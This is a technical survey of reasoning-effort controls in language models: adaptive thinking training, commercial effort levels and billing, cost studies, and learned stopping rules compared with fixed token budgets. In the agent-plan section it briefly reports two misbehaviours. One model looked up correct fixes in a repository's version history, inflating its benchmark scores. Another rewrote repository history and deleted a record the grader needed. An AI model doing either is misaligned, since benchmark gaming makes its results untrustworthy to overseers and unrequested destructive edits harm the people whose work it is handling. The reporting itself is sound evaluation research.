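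Sixteen failed attempts don't reliably show that a model can't solve a question, because a model that solves it one time in ten will fail all 16 attempts 19% of the time. Training would then reward the model for declining a question it can sometimes solve. The loss is small for each such question but grows with the number of them. Zhou and colleagues also found that a smaller bonus, δ = 0.05, gave higher accuracy (75.9% on mathematics for Qwen3-4B) but smaller savings (5,800 tokens).

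### Whether the choice follows uncertainty

A model's choice of effort is only useful if it tracks how much the model would gain from reasoning. A model could instead choose effort based on surface features that correlate with difficulty in the training data, such as the style of a grade-school word problem. Both models would use few tokens on GSM8K and many on AIME, so they would look equally adaptive across benchmarks.

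Two results suggest that models respond to difficulty itself. Kassenaar and colleagues' model used NoThink mostly on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels and Long mostly on the hardest, though it never saw the levels in training. When Zhou and colleagues removed the reward for accurate estimates of success, their model used about 81% of the original tokens on both benchmarks tested, so the savings seem to depend on the estimates. But harder levels also contain different topics and longer questions, and an estimate based only on the topic can be accurate on average.

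The GSM8K results fit the surface explanation better. AdaCtrl tagged over 99% of those questions as easy, yet forcing the "[Hard]" tag raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Kassenaar and colleagues' model also treated nearly all of them as easy, and it scored 5 points lower than the original model. Both models seem to have classified the benchmark as a whole and missed the few questions that needed more work.

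None of these studies separated the two explanations directly. One way to do so would be to take questions of the same type and similar length, measure how often the model solves each with and without long reasoning, and check whether it chooses long reasoning on the questions where it helps.

Results on other subjects give some indirect evidence that these models learned more than the look of mathematics problems, since a model that had learned only that should do badly elsewhere. AdaptThink's 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics, cut its tokens by 32% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, while its accuracy went from 63.4% to 63.6%. It skipped thinking on only 16% of the questions. BET's savings on other subjects were as large as on mathematics.

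The four-budget version of DeepScaleR scored 34.7% on GPQA Diamond using 2,101 tokens, compared with 33.8% using 4,762 tokens before training. But the L1 model used only 1,227 tokens and scored 33.3%, which is 1.4 points, or fewer than three questions, below the four-budget version. These scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the benchmark can't show whether the adaptive choice was worth the extra tokens.

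### What laboratories have published

Commercial models now come with several effort settings. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, the best-known public one, doesn't cover effort because it scores only the final answer and its format.

Other laboratories have described parts of the process, including in the Qwen3 and HyperCLOVA X THINK reports. Huang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5 reward responses that are short relative to a baseline length. *DLER* and *Apriel-Reasoner* give the length penalties used on whole models. Of the designs in this section, AdaCtrl is closest to a product's effort setting, because a user can change the amount of reasoning with a single word.

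## Set the effort level on a commercial model

Customers of a commercial service can't use most of the methods described so far, because they can't retrain the model and usually can't read its reasoning. They can only set an effort level and a cap on output tokens, and the model decides how much to think within those settings.

### What the customer can set

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models assess each request and decide whether to think and how much. A simple factual question may get no thinking, and a conversation can include turns with and without it. The customer steers this with five effort levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and no level guarantees that the model will think on a given request. The only hard limit is the max_tokens parameter, which covers the thinking and the visible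 response together.

OpenAI and Google divide the decision in much the same way. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "dynamic thinking", which adjusts to the complexity of the request, and a level that controls it. Google's cap doesn't change how the model plans its thinking, so a small cap only cuts the response off. Google still bills for the thinking, so it recommends lowering the level instead.

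| Model | Levels | Level if the customer sets none | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | max_tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | max_tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | max_output_tokens |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | max_output_tokens |

Users can't turn off thinking on several of the newest models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error if a request tries to disable it, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the level "none". OpenAI also sells a separate "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on each request at any effort level and the customer pays for all of it.

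Customers can also ask in a message for more or less thinking. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." or a sentence asking for a direct answer. It warns that the exact wording matters and that Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't reliably think less when asked, so it advises changing the effort level first.

### From token budgets to effort levels

Effort levels have largely replaced thinking budgets, which are limits that customers set in tokens. On Google Cloud, customers could set the budget for Gemini 2.5 models with a slider. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Gemini 3 and later models still accept a budget for backwards compatibility, but may then perform unexpectedly. Anthropic's Claude API now returns an error if a request to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 contains a thinking budget.

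When Claude 4.6 moved to effort levels, FutureSearch, an AI company, called the change a win for "plug and play" use, though the writer preferred more control. Token budgets were never as exact as they looked, since Claude often used less than its whole budget and Kraishan found other models exceeding theirs. But a token is the same unit in every request to a model, while the same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking. Anthropic says that a level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. Levels are even less comparable across companies, because each developer trains them differently.

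Providers also choose the default level, and they change it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, to xhigh, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. On the API, Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a customer who never set a level dropped one level by switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

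### Why the providers let the model decide

Anthropic's main argument is that the right amount of reasoning varies between requests and between the steps of a long task. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, gives the example of an agent that plans to test three possible causes of a bug. If the first test finds the bug, the model can skip the other two. A token budget set in advance can't account for this.

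The effort setting works like the formula for the trade-off between accuracy and tokens. The customer chooses a named level, which acts as λ, the weight on token use, and the model picks the number of tokens for each question. Hallie describes the default as the level at which Claude uses as many tokens as most people would want. A customer for whom mistakes matter much more or much less than usual has a reason to choose another level.

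If the model did this well, it would use about the same number of tokens on an easy task at every level, because further reasoning would have almost no value. Hallie says that Claude generally won't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher levels, and that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training. Some increase would still be reasonable, since a model can't be certain its answer is right, and higher levels put less weight on saving tokens, which makes another check worthwhile.

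### Whether a higher level solves more tasks

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort levels on eight models, including three sizes of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. The tasks, prompts and software stayed the same at every level. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, ask single questions, with ten attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and four at each of 198 GPQA questions. The other two test agents on longer jobs. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, from which the paper uses 44 tasks, asks for changes to real software. Each agent task ran once per effort level.

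These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three sizes:

| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

Most of the gain on single questions comes from turning reasoning on at all. Smaller models gain more from the higher effort levels than larger models do. From low to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 75.7% to 96.7% on AIME and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench. Even at xhigh, it solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than Sol did at low.

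Average scores don't show which tasks a model solves at one effort level and fails at a higher one. When Sol's effort went from high to xhigh, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. An open model called Inkling gained a net 16 questions on GPQA when its effort went from low to medium, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

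These losses may be due to chance, so they don't show that extra effort made the model worse at those tasks. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time at both levels will solve a task at the lower level and fail it at the higher one in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3). If high and xhigh were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran four repeats on another programming benchmark and found reversals about as often as chance would produce them. A customer who runs a task once can therefore fail at the top level on a task that a lower level would have solved.

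### What the extra tokens pay for

Sun and colleagues then compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more effort could not improve the success rate. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the mean cost by 2.5 for Sol and by 3.0 for Sonnet 5. The largest increase across all models and benchmarks was 42-fold. They conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adjusts to difficulty. That fits poorly with Hallie's description, although a terminal task that a model solves at every level may not be simple.

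Much of the extra cost in agent tasks comes from processing the history again with each call to the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's mean cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as the mean number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Input charges account for 44% of the added cost.

The same mechanism can make the "none" setting expensive. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

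*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Kimi K3, which shows its full reasoning. The researchers ran the model at four effort levels on four agent benchmarks covering customer service, programming and general tool use, and compared the results task by task.

| Change of level | Change in tokens | Success rate | Extra tokens on tasks with the same outcome | Extra tokens on failures that became successes |
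|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to Low | −1.48 million | slightly higher | – | – |
| Low to High | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| High to Max | +0.80 million | no measurable gain | 81% | 12% |

Some of the tokens spent on tasks whose outcomes don't change can't be avoided, because nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will change. Zeng and colleagues therefore had another model mark the text that an agent could have left out, such as repeated plans. As a check, they removed repetition and padding from the reasoning while the agent worked. This cut the reasoning by 41% on one benchmark, where success went from 89.0% to 89.5%, and by 46% on the other, where success went from 65.0% to 62.3%.

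By this measure, 66% of the reasoning at Max was still useful. On the tasks that both High and Max solved, Max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of wasted reasoning rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The model mostly took longer routes to the same result, so trimming repetitive text wouldn't fix this.

### How effort changes an agent's plan

For an agent, the effort level affects more than the length of its reasoning. Hallie says that at higher effort Claude reads more files, runs more tests and gets further with the task before it returns to the user, while at lower effort it is more likely to ask for more context. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when the agent prompt is long.

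Sun and colleagues found that higher effort also changed how Sol solved problems. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the software's version history can contain the correct fix, which Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks solved out of 44 | low | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 27 | 34 |
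| History removed, internet restricted | 26 | 26 |

After the correction, the whole gain from higher effort disappeared, but other models kept theirs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, still rose from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at max. An operator who tests effort levels on tasks with answers the agent can look up may therefore be measuring how hard the agent searches for them.

Models also checked their work more at higher effort, but they didn't always check the right things. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both its highest and lowest effort levels, it made 12.3 checks per task at the highest and 6.6 at the lowest. On another task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort but rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the grader required, while at a lower level it passed.

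The amount a model reasons at a given effort level can also depend on its harness, the program that connects it to its tools. Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another at the same effort level. A level that works well in one product may therefore be a poor choice in another.

### Costs vary between identical calls

A customer can't predict the price of a call from its effort level. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent the 30 problems of AIME 2026 to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. Anthropic documents these as the same request, because high is this model's default.

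| | Effort set to high | Effort not set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Mean cost per call | $0.080 | $0.070 |
| Median cost per call | $0.042 | $0.041 |
| Most expensive call | $0.587 | $0.533 |

The mean cost was $0.010 higher with the explicit setting (95% interval $0.002 to $0.020). Both requests ran at high effort, so the difference doesn't show how high effort compares with lower effort. It is also weak evidence that the wording of the request matters, because Moon always sent the explicit request first and one call on one problem accounts for about a quarter of the difference.

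That competition problem shows what can go wrong when the model decides how much to think. With effort not set, all five calls gave a wrong answer for $0.0006 each, less than a fiftieth of the median cost, so the model had probably skipped its reasoning. With effort set to high, some calls again gave a wrong answer for $0.0006, but one cost $0.39 and found the right answer. The more capable Claude Fable 5 answered all 30 problems correctly, at a median cost of $0.10 and a maximum of $1.99.

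### Who pays for the model's decision

The customer pays for more tokens and waits longer when the model thinks too much, and gets the wrong answer when it thinks too little. The provider decides how the model chooses how much to think, and earns more when the model writes more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google bill for the full reasoning but show at most a summary. Customers can see how many tokens they paid for, but not what the model used them for. In Anthropic's sample bill, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking tokens.

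Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it. A car owner whose car works after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and a correct answer likewise doesn't show that a lower effort level would have failed. Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make reasoning charges verifiable and state what each level controls.

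Many Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the conversation, and the customer pays for it again as input on each later turn. If the model thinks for 5,000 tokens in the first turn, ten more turns add 50,000 input tokens. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens and $4 per million input tokens, so the thinking costs $0.10 as output and another $0.20 as input over those ten turns. Caching reduces the second figure by storing the processed text, which is then much cheaper to reuse.

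Changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation can make that cache unusable. A script from Anthropic sends three requests about the same book chapter. The second reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third changes the effort from medium to low, reads nothing from the cache and has to store all 3,546 tokens again. The stored text no longer matches because the software writes the effort level into the prompt. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way to change the level for later messages without altering the earlier text.

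Waiting can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues estimate the full cost of a task as

full cost = API bill + hourly wage × output tokens / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At their US average wage of $33.54 an hour, waiting for a response of 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second costs $1.86, compared with $0.20 for the tokens at Opus 5.5's price. For Sol at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, waiting made up 73% of the full cost of $4.62. These figures assume the user does nothing else while waiting, so they are an upper estimate for anyone who leaves an agent running in the background.

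### Start low and retry after a failure

Choosing the right level for each task in advance is hard, even for the model. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a level based on the task description, and this was not consistently better than assigning levels at random. Running every task at the lowest level, then retrying at the highest only if a correctness check failed, gave better results.

This method, called naïve laddering, solved at least as many tasks as always using the top effort level, for every model and benchmark. The median cost saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, but four of the eight models cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88.3% more.

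A simple calculation gives a first idea of when laddering saves money. If a task costs c_low at the lowest level and c_high at the highest, and the lowest level solves a share s of the tasks, then

average cost = c_low + (1 − s) × c_high

This is less than c_high whenever c_low / c_high is smaller than s. For Sol on Terminal-Bench, the ratio was about 0.40 and s was 0.76, so the formula predicts a saving of 37%. The actual saving was less than half of that, probably because the tasks that fail at low effort also use the most tokens.

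The comparison favours laddering in one respect, because laddering gives the model a second attempt at every failed task, while the fixed level gives it only one. Laddering relies on the benchmark's own grader to identify the failed attempts, so a customer without tests or some other reliable check can't use the method.

### Choose a level and a cap

1. **Collect real tasks.** Take a sample of the requests that the system will handle, with a way to check the results. Start at the provider's default level, with a generous cap. For Opus 5 at xhigh or max, Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens.

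2. **Run every level on the same tasks.** Record whether each result is right, the thinking tokens, the whole bill including input, and the reason the response ended. Repeat the runs if possible. When comparing two levels, count only the tasks on which they disagree. If there are 13, the higher level should win at least 10, because two equally good levels would produce that less than 5% of the time.

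3. **Work out the price of each extra success.** With these invented results, a customer who values a solved task at $2 should choose medium. The cost per solved task would have pointed to low, because it ignores what a failure costs.

| Level | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Cost of each extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | $0.10 | 70% | $0.14 | – |
| medium | $0.16 | 76% | $0.21 | $1.00 |
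| high | $0.30 | 79% | $0.38 | $4.67 |

4. **Look at the failures.** Hallie recommends checking first whether the prompt was clear and the model had the files and tools it needed. If it skipped a file or didn't run the tests, raise the level. If it had everything, clearly tried and still got it wrong, use a more capable model. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* lists signs of too much effort, including longer answers that are no better and a model that talks itself out of a correct one.

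5. **Set the cap from the recorded lengths.** Put it above the longest successful response. If responses still hit it, raise the cap where the extra reasoning was needed and lower the level where it wasn't.

6. **Limit the whole task as well.** In an agent, max_tokens applies to each request separately. Thirty requests capped at 16,000 tokens each could write 480,000 tokens, or $9.60 at Opus 5.5's price, before counting input. Sun and colleagues stopped each SWE-Bench Pro run at $5 or 250 calls.

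7. **Keep a record, and test again when the model changes.** Log the model, the level and the tokens for every call. If the level changes in the middle of a conversation, log that separately, because OpenAI's responses go on reporting the original setting.

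## Compare the adaptive rule with the best fixed budget

Most of the token savings that papers report for stopping rules and retrained models are relative to full reasoning. Almost any method looks good by that measure, because even a single cap on every question saves tokens. Dong and colleagues also compared their learned stopping rule with a fixed budget, allowing each to lose at most 5% of questions. With Qwen3-32B on the word problems of GSM8K, the rule used 50.6% fewer tokens than full reasoning and the fixed budget used 33.6% fewer, so the rule added only 17.0 points. On MMLU-Pro, the rule saved 19.2%, less than the 33.4% saved by a fixed budget.

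### What makes the comparison fair

A fair test compares how many tokens the adaptive rule and the fixed budget use on the same questions when both get the same share wrong. The count includes every token used for checking, and the fixed budget is chosen as carefully as the rule's threshold.

Both methods must be allowed the same loss in accuracy, because either can save more tokens by getting more questions wrong. *TRACES* (2026) instead compares accuracy at similar token use. For most settings of its stopping method, it includes a fixed budget that uses about as many tokens. It sets these budgets in proportion to the average token count for each model and dataset, so an operator repeating the test has to measure that average first.

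An adaptive rule can easily beat a badly chosen fixed budget. Dong and colleagues tried fixed budgets in steps of 128 tokens up to 1,024 and in steps of 256 beyond that. If they had tried only the 14 lengths at which their learned rule checks the trace, the fixed budget would have saved 2.7 points less on average and 7.0 points less in the most extreme case.

Leaving out the tokens used by the checks makes the adaptive rule look better than it is, and overcounting them makes it look worse. When Dong and colleagues counted every check as 48 tokens, the most a check could use, instead of the few it really used, the rule's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B fell from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the fixed budget's 33.1%.

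### Fifteen comparisons

Dong and colleagues ran this test on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The four models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two models distilled from R1. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics word problems. The researchers recorded one trace per question and trained the learned rule on 348 to 500 separate questions. Then they split each benchmark in half at random, 50 times. Each time, they used one half to certify both methods at a limit of 5% lost questions with 95% confidence, and the other half to measure the savings.

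Each cell of the table gives the tokens saved by the fixed budget, then by the learned rule.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1%, 45.7% | 33.6%, 50.6% | 16.5%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7%, 25.2% | 18.3%, 28.7% | 22.9%, 18.8% | 21.2%, 14.9% |
| AQuA | 18.7%, 29.1% | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 19.2% | – | – |
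| MMLU-Pro | 31.1%, 26.0% | 33.4%, 19.2% | 24.2%, 19.8% | 30.2%, 23.9% |

On average the learned rule saved 22.7% and the fixed budget 20.5%, although the fixed budget won eight of the comparisons and the rule seven. The rule's clearest lead was with the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more and lost 2.4 to 2.9 points of accuracy, about as much as the fixed budget did. On MMLU-Pro the fixed budget saved more with all four models, by 4.4 to 14.3 points.

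Some of these leads are less reliable than others. When Dong and colleagues resampled the traces with two more seeds, the rule's lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points, but the result on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B ranged from a 5.2-point lead for the fixed budget to a 3.4-point lead for the rule. The rule's 14.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B came with a higher loss, 1.8% of the test questions against 1.0% for the fixed budget. At equal actual loss, the lead shrinks to 3.7 points.

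The two R1 models are a special case on GSM8K because they have little reasoning to cut. Their traces average under 200 tokens, since they work out most of the solution in the visible answer. If the test treats that visible answer as the result of full reasoning, the learned rule wins both comparisons.

Dong and colleagues also tested rules that each use a single signal: the confidence of the provisional answer, its entropy, a jump in confidence, or agreement with earlier answers. When the four were certified together, so that the operator could use whichever worked best, they saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 settings. Agreement alone saved less in 14. The checks added only 0.8–7.2% to the reasoning tokens. But a signal that is sometimes confident about a wrong answer needs a cautious threshold to keep lost questions under 5%, and such a threshold seldom stops the reasoning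 early. Certifying four signals at once also makes the test stricter for each. These were simple versions of the signals tested under one protocol, so the result can't be used to rank the original systems.

### Late answers and unsolvable questions

Whether the adaptive rule or the best fixed budget wins depends on the task, and two invented sets of 100 questions show the two main causes. In both sets, full reasoning takes 8,000 tokens on every question, and a method may lose at most five correct answers. The adaptive rule stops 500 tokens after the model's answer becomes correct and stays correct, and runs to the end if that never happens.

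| | Set with late answers | Set with unsolvable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right from 1,000 tokens on | 90 | 60 |
| Right only from 6,000 tokens on | 10 | 0 |
| Never right | 0 | 40 |
| Shortest permitted fixed budget | 6,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Saving, fixed budget | 25% | 88% |
| Saving, adaptive rule | 75% | 49% |

In the set with late answers, the fixed budget has to be long for every question because ten of them are slow. In the other set, the fixed budget cuts off the 40 questions that full reasoning gets wrong, which loses no correct answers. The adaptive rule wastes 8,000 tokens on each of those 40 questions.

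Among the GPQA Diamond questions that the two Qwen3 models eventually solve, one in ten settles only after 5,835 to 7,524 tokens, compared with 2,048 to 3,072 on MMLU-Pro. The certified fixed budgets on GPQA Diamond therefore had to be long, and saved under 5%.

With full reasoning, the models got 18–41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, depending on the model, compared with 3–8% for the Qwen3 models on mathematics. The MMLU-Pro questions they got wrong accounted for 40–66% of the tokens the fixed budget saved on that benchmark. The learned rule saved fewer tokens on these questions, even though Dong and colleagues had trained it to recognise that stopping early on them is safe.

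The share of unsolvable questions doesn't by itself determine whether the adaptive rule beats the fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, full reasoning got 37–38% of the questions wrong, but the learned rule still won because answers that came late kept the fixed budget long. The quality of the rule's signals also matters. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, removing the confidence features from the learned rule cut its saving by 9.7 points on average. On MMLU-Pro, removing them raised the saving for all four models, and for three of the four, a classifier given only the number of tokens used so far saved about as much as the full one. Such a rule is close to a fixed budget but needs extra computation for its checks.

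### The permitted loss and the price of a check

An operator who tolerates more lost questions may also need a different method. The table shows the learned rule's saving minus the fixed budget's, in points, at four levels of permitted loss.

| Questions that may be lost | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +11.5 | +13.8 | +9.5 | +7.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | +14.6 | +9.5 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
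| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | −14.3 | −3.9 | −4.4 | +2.0 |

In eight of the 15 settings, the better method changed at least once. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the fixed budget's saving with Qwen3-32B rises from 4.7% to 55.0% once the budget is allowed to lose a fifth of the questions, because it no longer has to cover the late answers.

A check costs more if the software must re-send the earlier text. With 14 possible checks, the learned rule beat the best fixed budget on Qwen3 mathematics only while a re-sent token cost less than about 3–8% as much as a written one. A re-sent token costs about 2.5% as much with a discounted cache and about 25% as much at the full input price. The table shows both cases for Qwen3-32B at a permitted loss of 5%. "Selected" means that the operator certifies fixed budgets and learned rules with 14, 7, 4 or 2 checks on the same questions and uses whichever is cheapest.

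| Price of a re-sent token | GSM8K: fixed | Learned, 14 checks | Selected | MMLU-Pro: fixed | Learned, 14 checks | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 33.4% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| 0.25 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

At the highest price, no certified rule with 14 checks was cheaper than full reasoning, so using 14 checks saved nothing. The selected method was at most 2.3 points worse than the better column. On a million GSM8K requests with free re-sending, it would save about 460 million tokens, compared with 315 million for the fixed budget.

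Committing to one method in advance is riskier than choosing between them on calibration questions. Across the 15 settings and three prices, always using the fixed budget would fall up to 17.0 points short of the better method, and always using the learned rule with 14 checks would fall up to 27.4 points short. Choosing between the two on calibration questions fell at most 4.0 points short, except on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where it fell 11.6 points short. That setting had only 99 calibration questions, and splitting the error level between two methods meant that not even one lost question was allowed.

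### Labelled data and waiting time

Both methods need questions with known answers for calibration, but the learned rule needs more for training. Dong and colleagues retrained it on only 50 questions in the seven settings where it had led. It kept at least three quarters of its lead in two settings and less than half in four. The rule has to handle 330 to 1,480 requests before it saves as many tokens as were used to record 50 training traces, and 2,170 to 5,210 requests to make up for the full set. These figures leave out the work of finding the right answers, which could be much greater if people have to write them.

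Both methods also shortened the mean wait when Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on their own server. On MATH-500, the mean response took 80% as long as full reasoning with the learned rule and 93% as long with the fixed budget. On MMLU-Pro, it took 65% as long with the learned rule and 60% with the fixed budget. The median wait on MMLU-Pro was 31 seconds with full reasoning, 32 with the fixed budget and 21 with the learned rule. For the slowest tenth of requests, the fixed budget was faster than the learned rule because it cuts only long traces. An operator who has promised a maximum waiting time should give the slowest requests more weight than the average.

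### What happens on a new task

A certified method can fail badly when the questions change. Dong and colleagues moved certified methods between 44 pairs of benchmarks. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs, so the learned rule gained no protection from reading each trace as it developed.

Most of the losses came from moving to a task that needs more reasoning. When the new benchmark had longer traces, the fixed budget exceeded the limit in 17 of 22 pairs and the learned rule in 16. After a move from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, for example, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of the questions and the learned rule lost 21.6%. In the worst pair, the fixed budget lost 50.8%. Moves to shorter traces were nearly always safe, but the fixed budget then saved only 6.7% on average, while one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

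Repeating the certification on half of the new benchmark's questions brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 pairs. The learned rule kept its old classifier and changed only its threshold. With the Qwen3 models, it saved 23.1%, slightly more than the recalibrated fixed budget's 21.1%, and retraining the classifier raised the saving to 28.2%. With the R1 models, the learned rule saved 8.2% with the old classifier and 14.3% with a retrained one, both less than the fixed budget's 19.4%.

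Benchmarks differ from each other more than a service's traffic usually changes from month to month. But when a homework helper adds university physics, the change in its traffic is similar to switching from one benchmark to another.

### Hidden states and a retrained model

Dong and colleagues also built a rule that reads Qwen3-8B's hidden states and asks for an answer only when it stops the reasoning. It saved 14.1% on MATH-500 and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 13.7% and 31.1% for the fixed budget. The classifier's ranking ability was only 0.69 to 0.73, and a better one might change the result. Because the rule requests an answer only once, it still saved tokens at the highest price for re-sent text, when the rule with 14 checks saved nothing.

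*Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's hidden states to predict how to divide tokens among questions. This method beat an equal split when the average budget was 16 to 96 tokens per question but did worse at higher averages, where its prediction errors mattered more.

Dong and colleagues compared rules applied to the original model with the 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink, a retrained version that learned to skip its reasoning. Their token counts included the visible answer.

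| | Original accuracy | AdaptThink | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4%, saves 36.4% | 86.6%, saves 9.4% | 86.0%, saves 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9%, saves 56.3% | 86.8%, saves 24.9% | 86.6%, saves 22.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7%, saves 19.6% | 55.9%, saves 28.5% | 55.8%, saves 19.3% |

On mathematics, which AdaptThink was trained on, it clearly beat the fixed budget on both accuracy and tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved more tokens, and AdaptThink got 9.5% of all questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly. Its accuracy fell by only one point, so it must also have answered nearly as many questions correctly that the original model had got wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a second run of the original model would also get some different questions right.

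### The same test on larger models

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* ran a similar comparison on seven larger hosted models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, and five multiple-choice benchmarks. When a method cut a trace short, Jev, a small decision model that scores the options without generating text, chose the answer based on roughly the last 1,000 tokens. For each pair of model and benchmark, the paper used four fifths of the questions to pick the cheapest method that lost at most one point of accuracy, then measured that method on the rest.

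A tuned fixed cap cut cost by 63.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.13 points. The best adaptive method, in which Jev checked the trace every 500 tokens, cut cost by 71.3% after counting every check, but lowered accuracy by another 0.45 points. Most of the saving therefore didn't require an adaptive rule.

The extra saving came mainly from the hard benchmarks. It was 21.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 12.6 on SuperGPQA, compared with about three on two sets of medical questions. It was zero on MMLU-Pro, where the chosen cap was 500 tokens for all seven models, so the rule never checked. This pattern fits the explanation from late answers. But the adaptive method also lost 2.59 points of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, more than the one point allowed on the training questions, while the fixed cap lost 0.83.

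OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, answering alone at low effort, cost less than each of the seven models stopped at 1,500 tokens and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. An operator who can switch models should therefore test a cheaper model alongside the adaptive rule and the best fixed budget.

### Ten published methods against the oracle

In their November 2026 audit, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten published stopping methods with a hindsight oracle. They used five models and eight benchmarks, of which five cover mathematics and science, one covers programming (LiveCodeBench) and two cover factual accuracy (TruthfulQA and HaluEval). They recorded a trace for each question and replayed it so that every method read the same text. The table gives the average accuracy for part of the audit.

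| | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics and science | R1-distilled Qwen3-8B, programs | Qwen3.5-4B, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 38.2% | 56.9% |
| Oracle | 89.4% | 86.5% | 51.4% | 68.3% |
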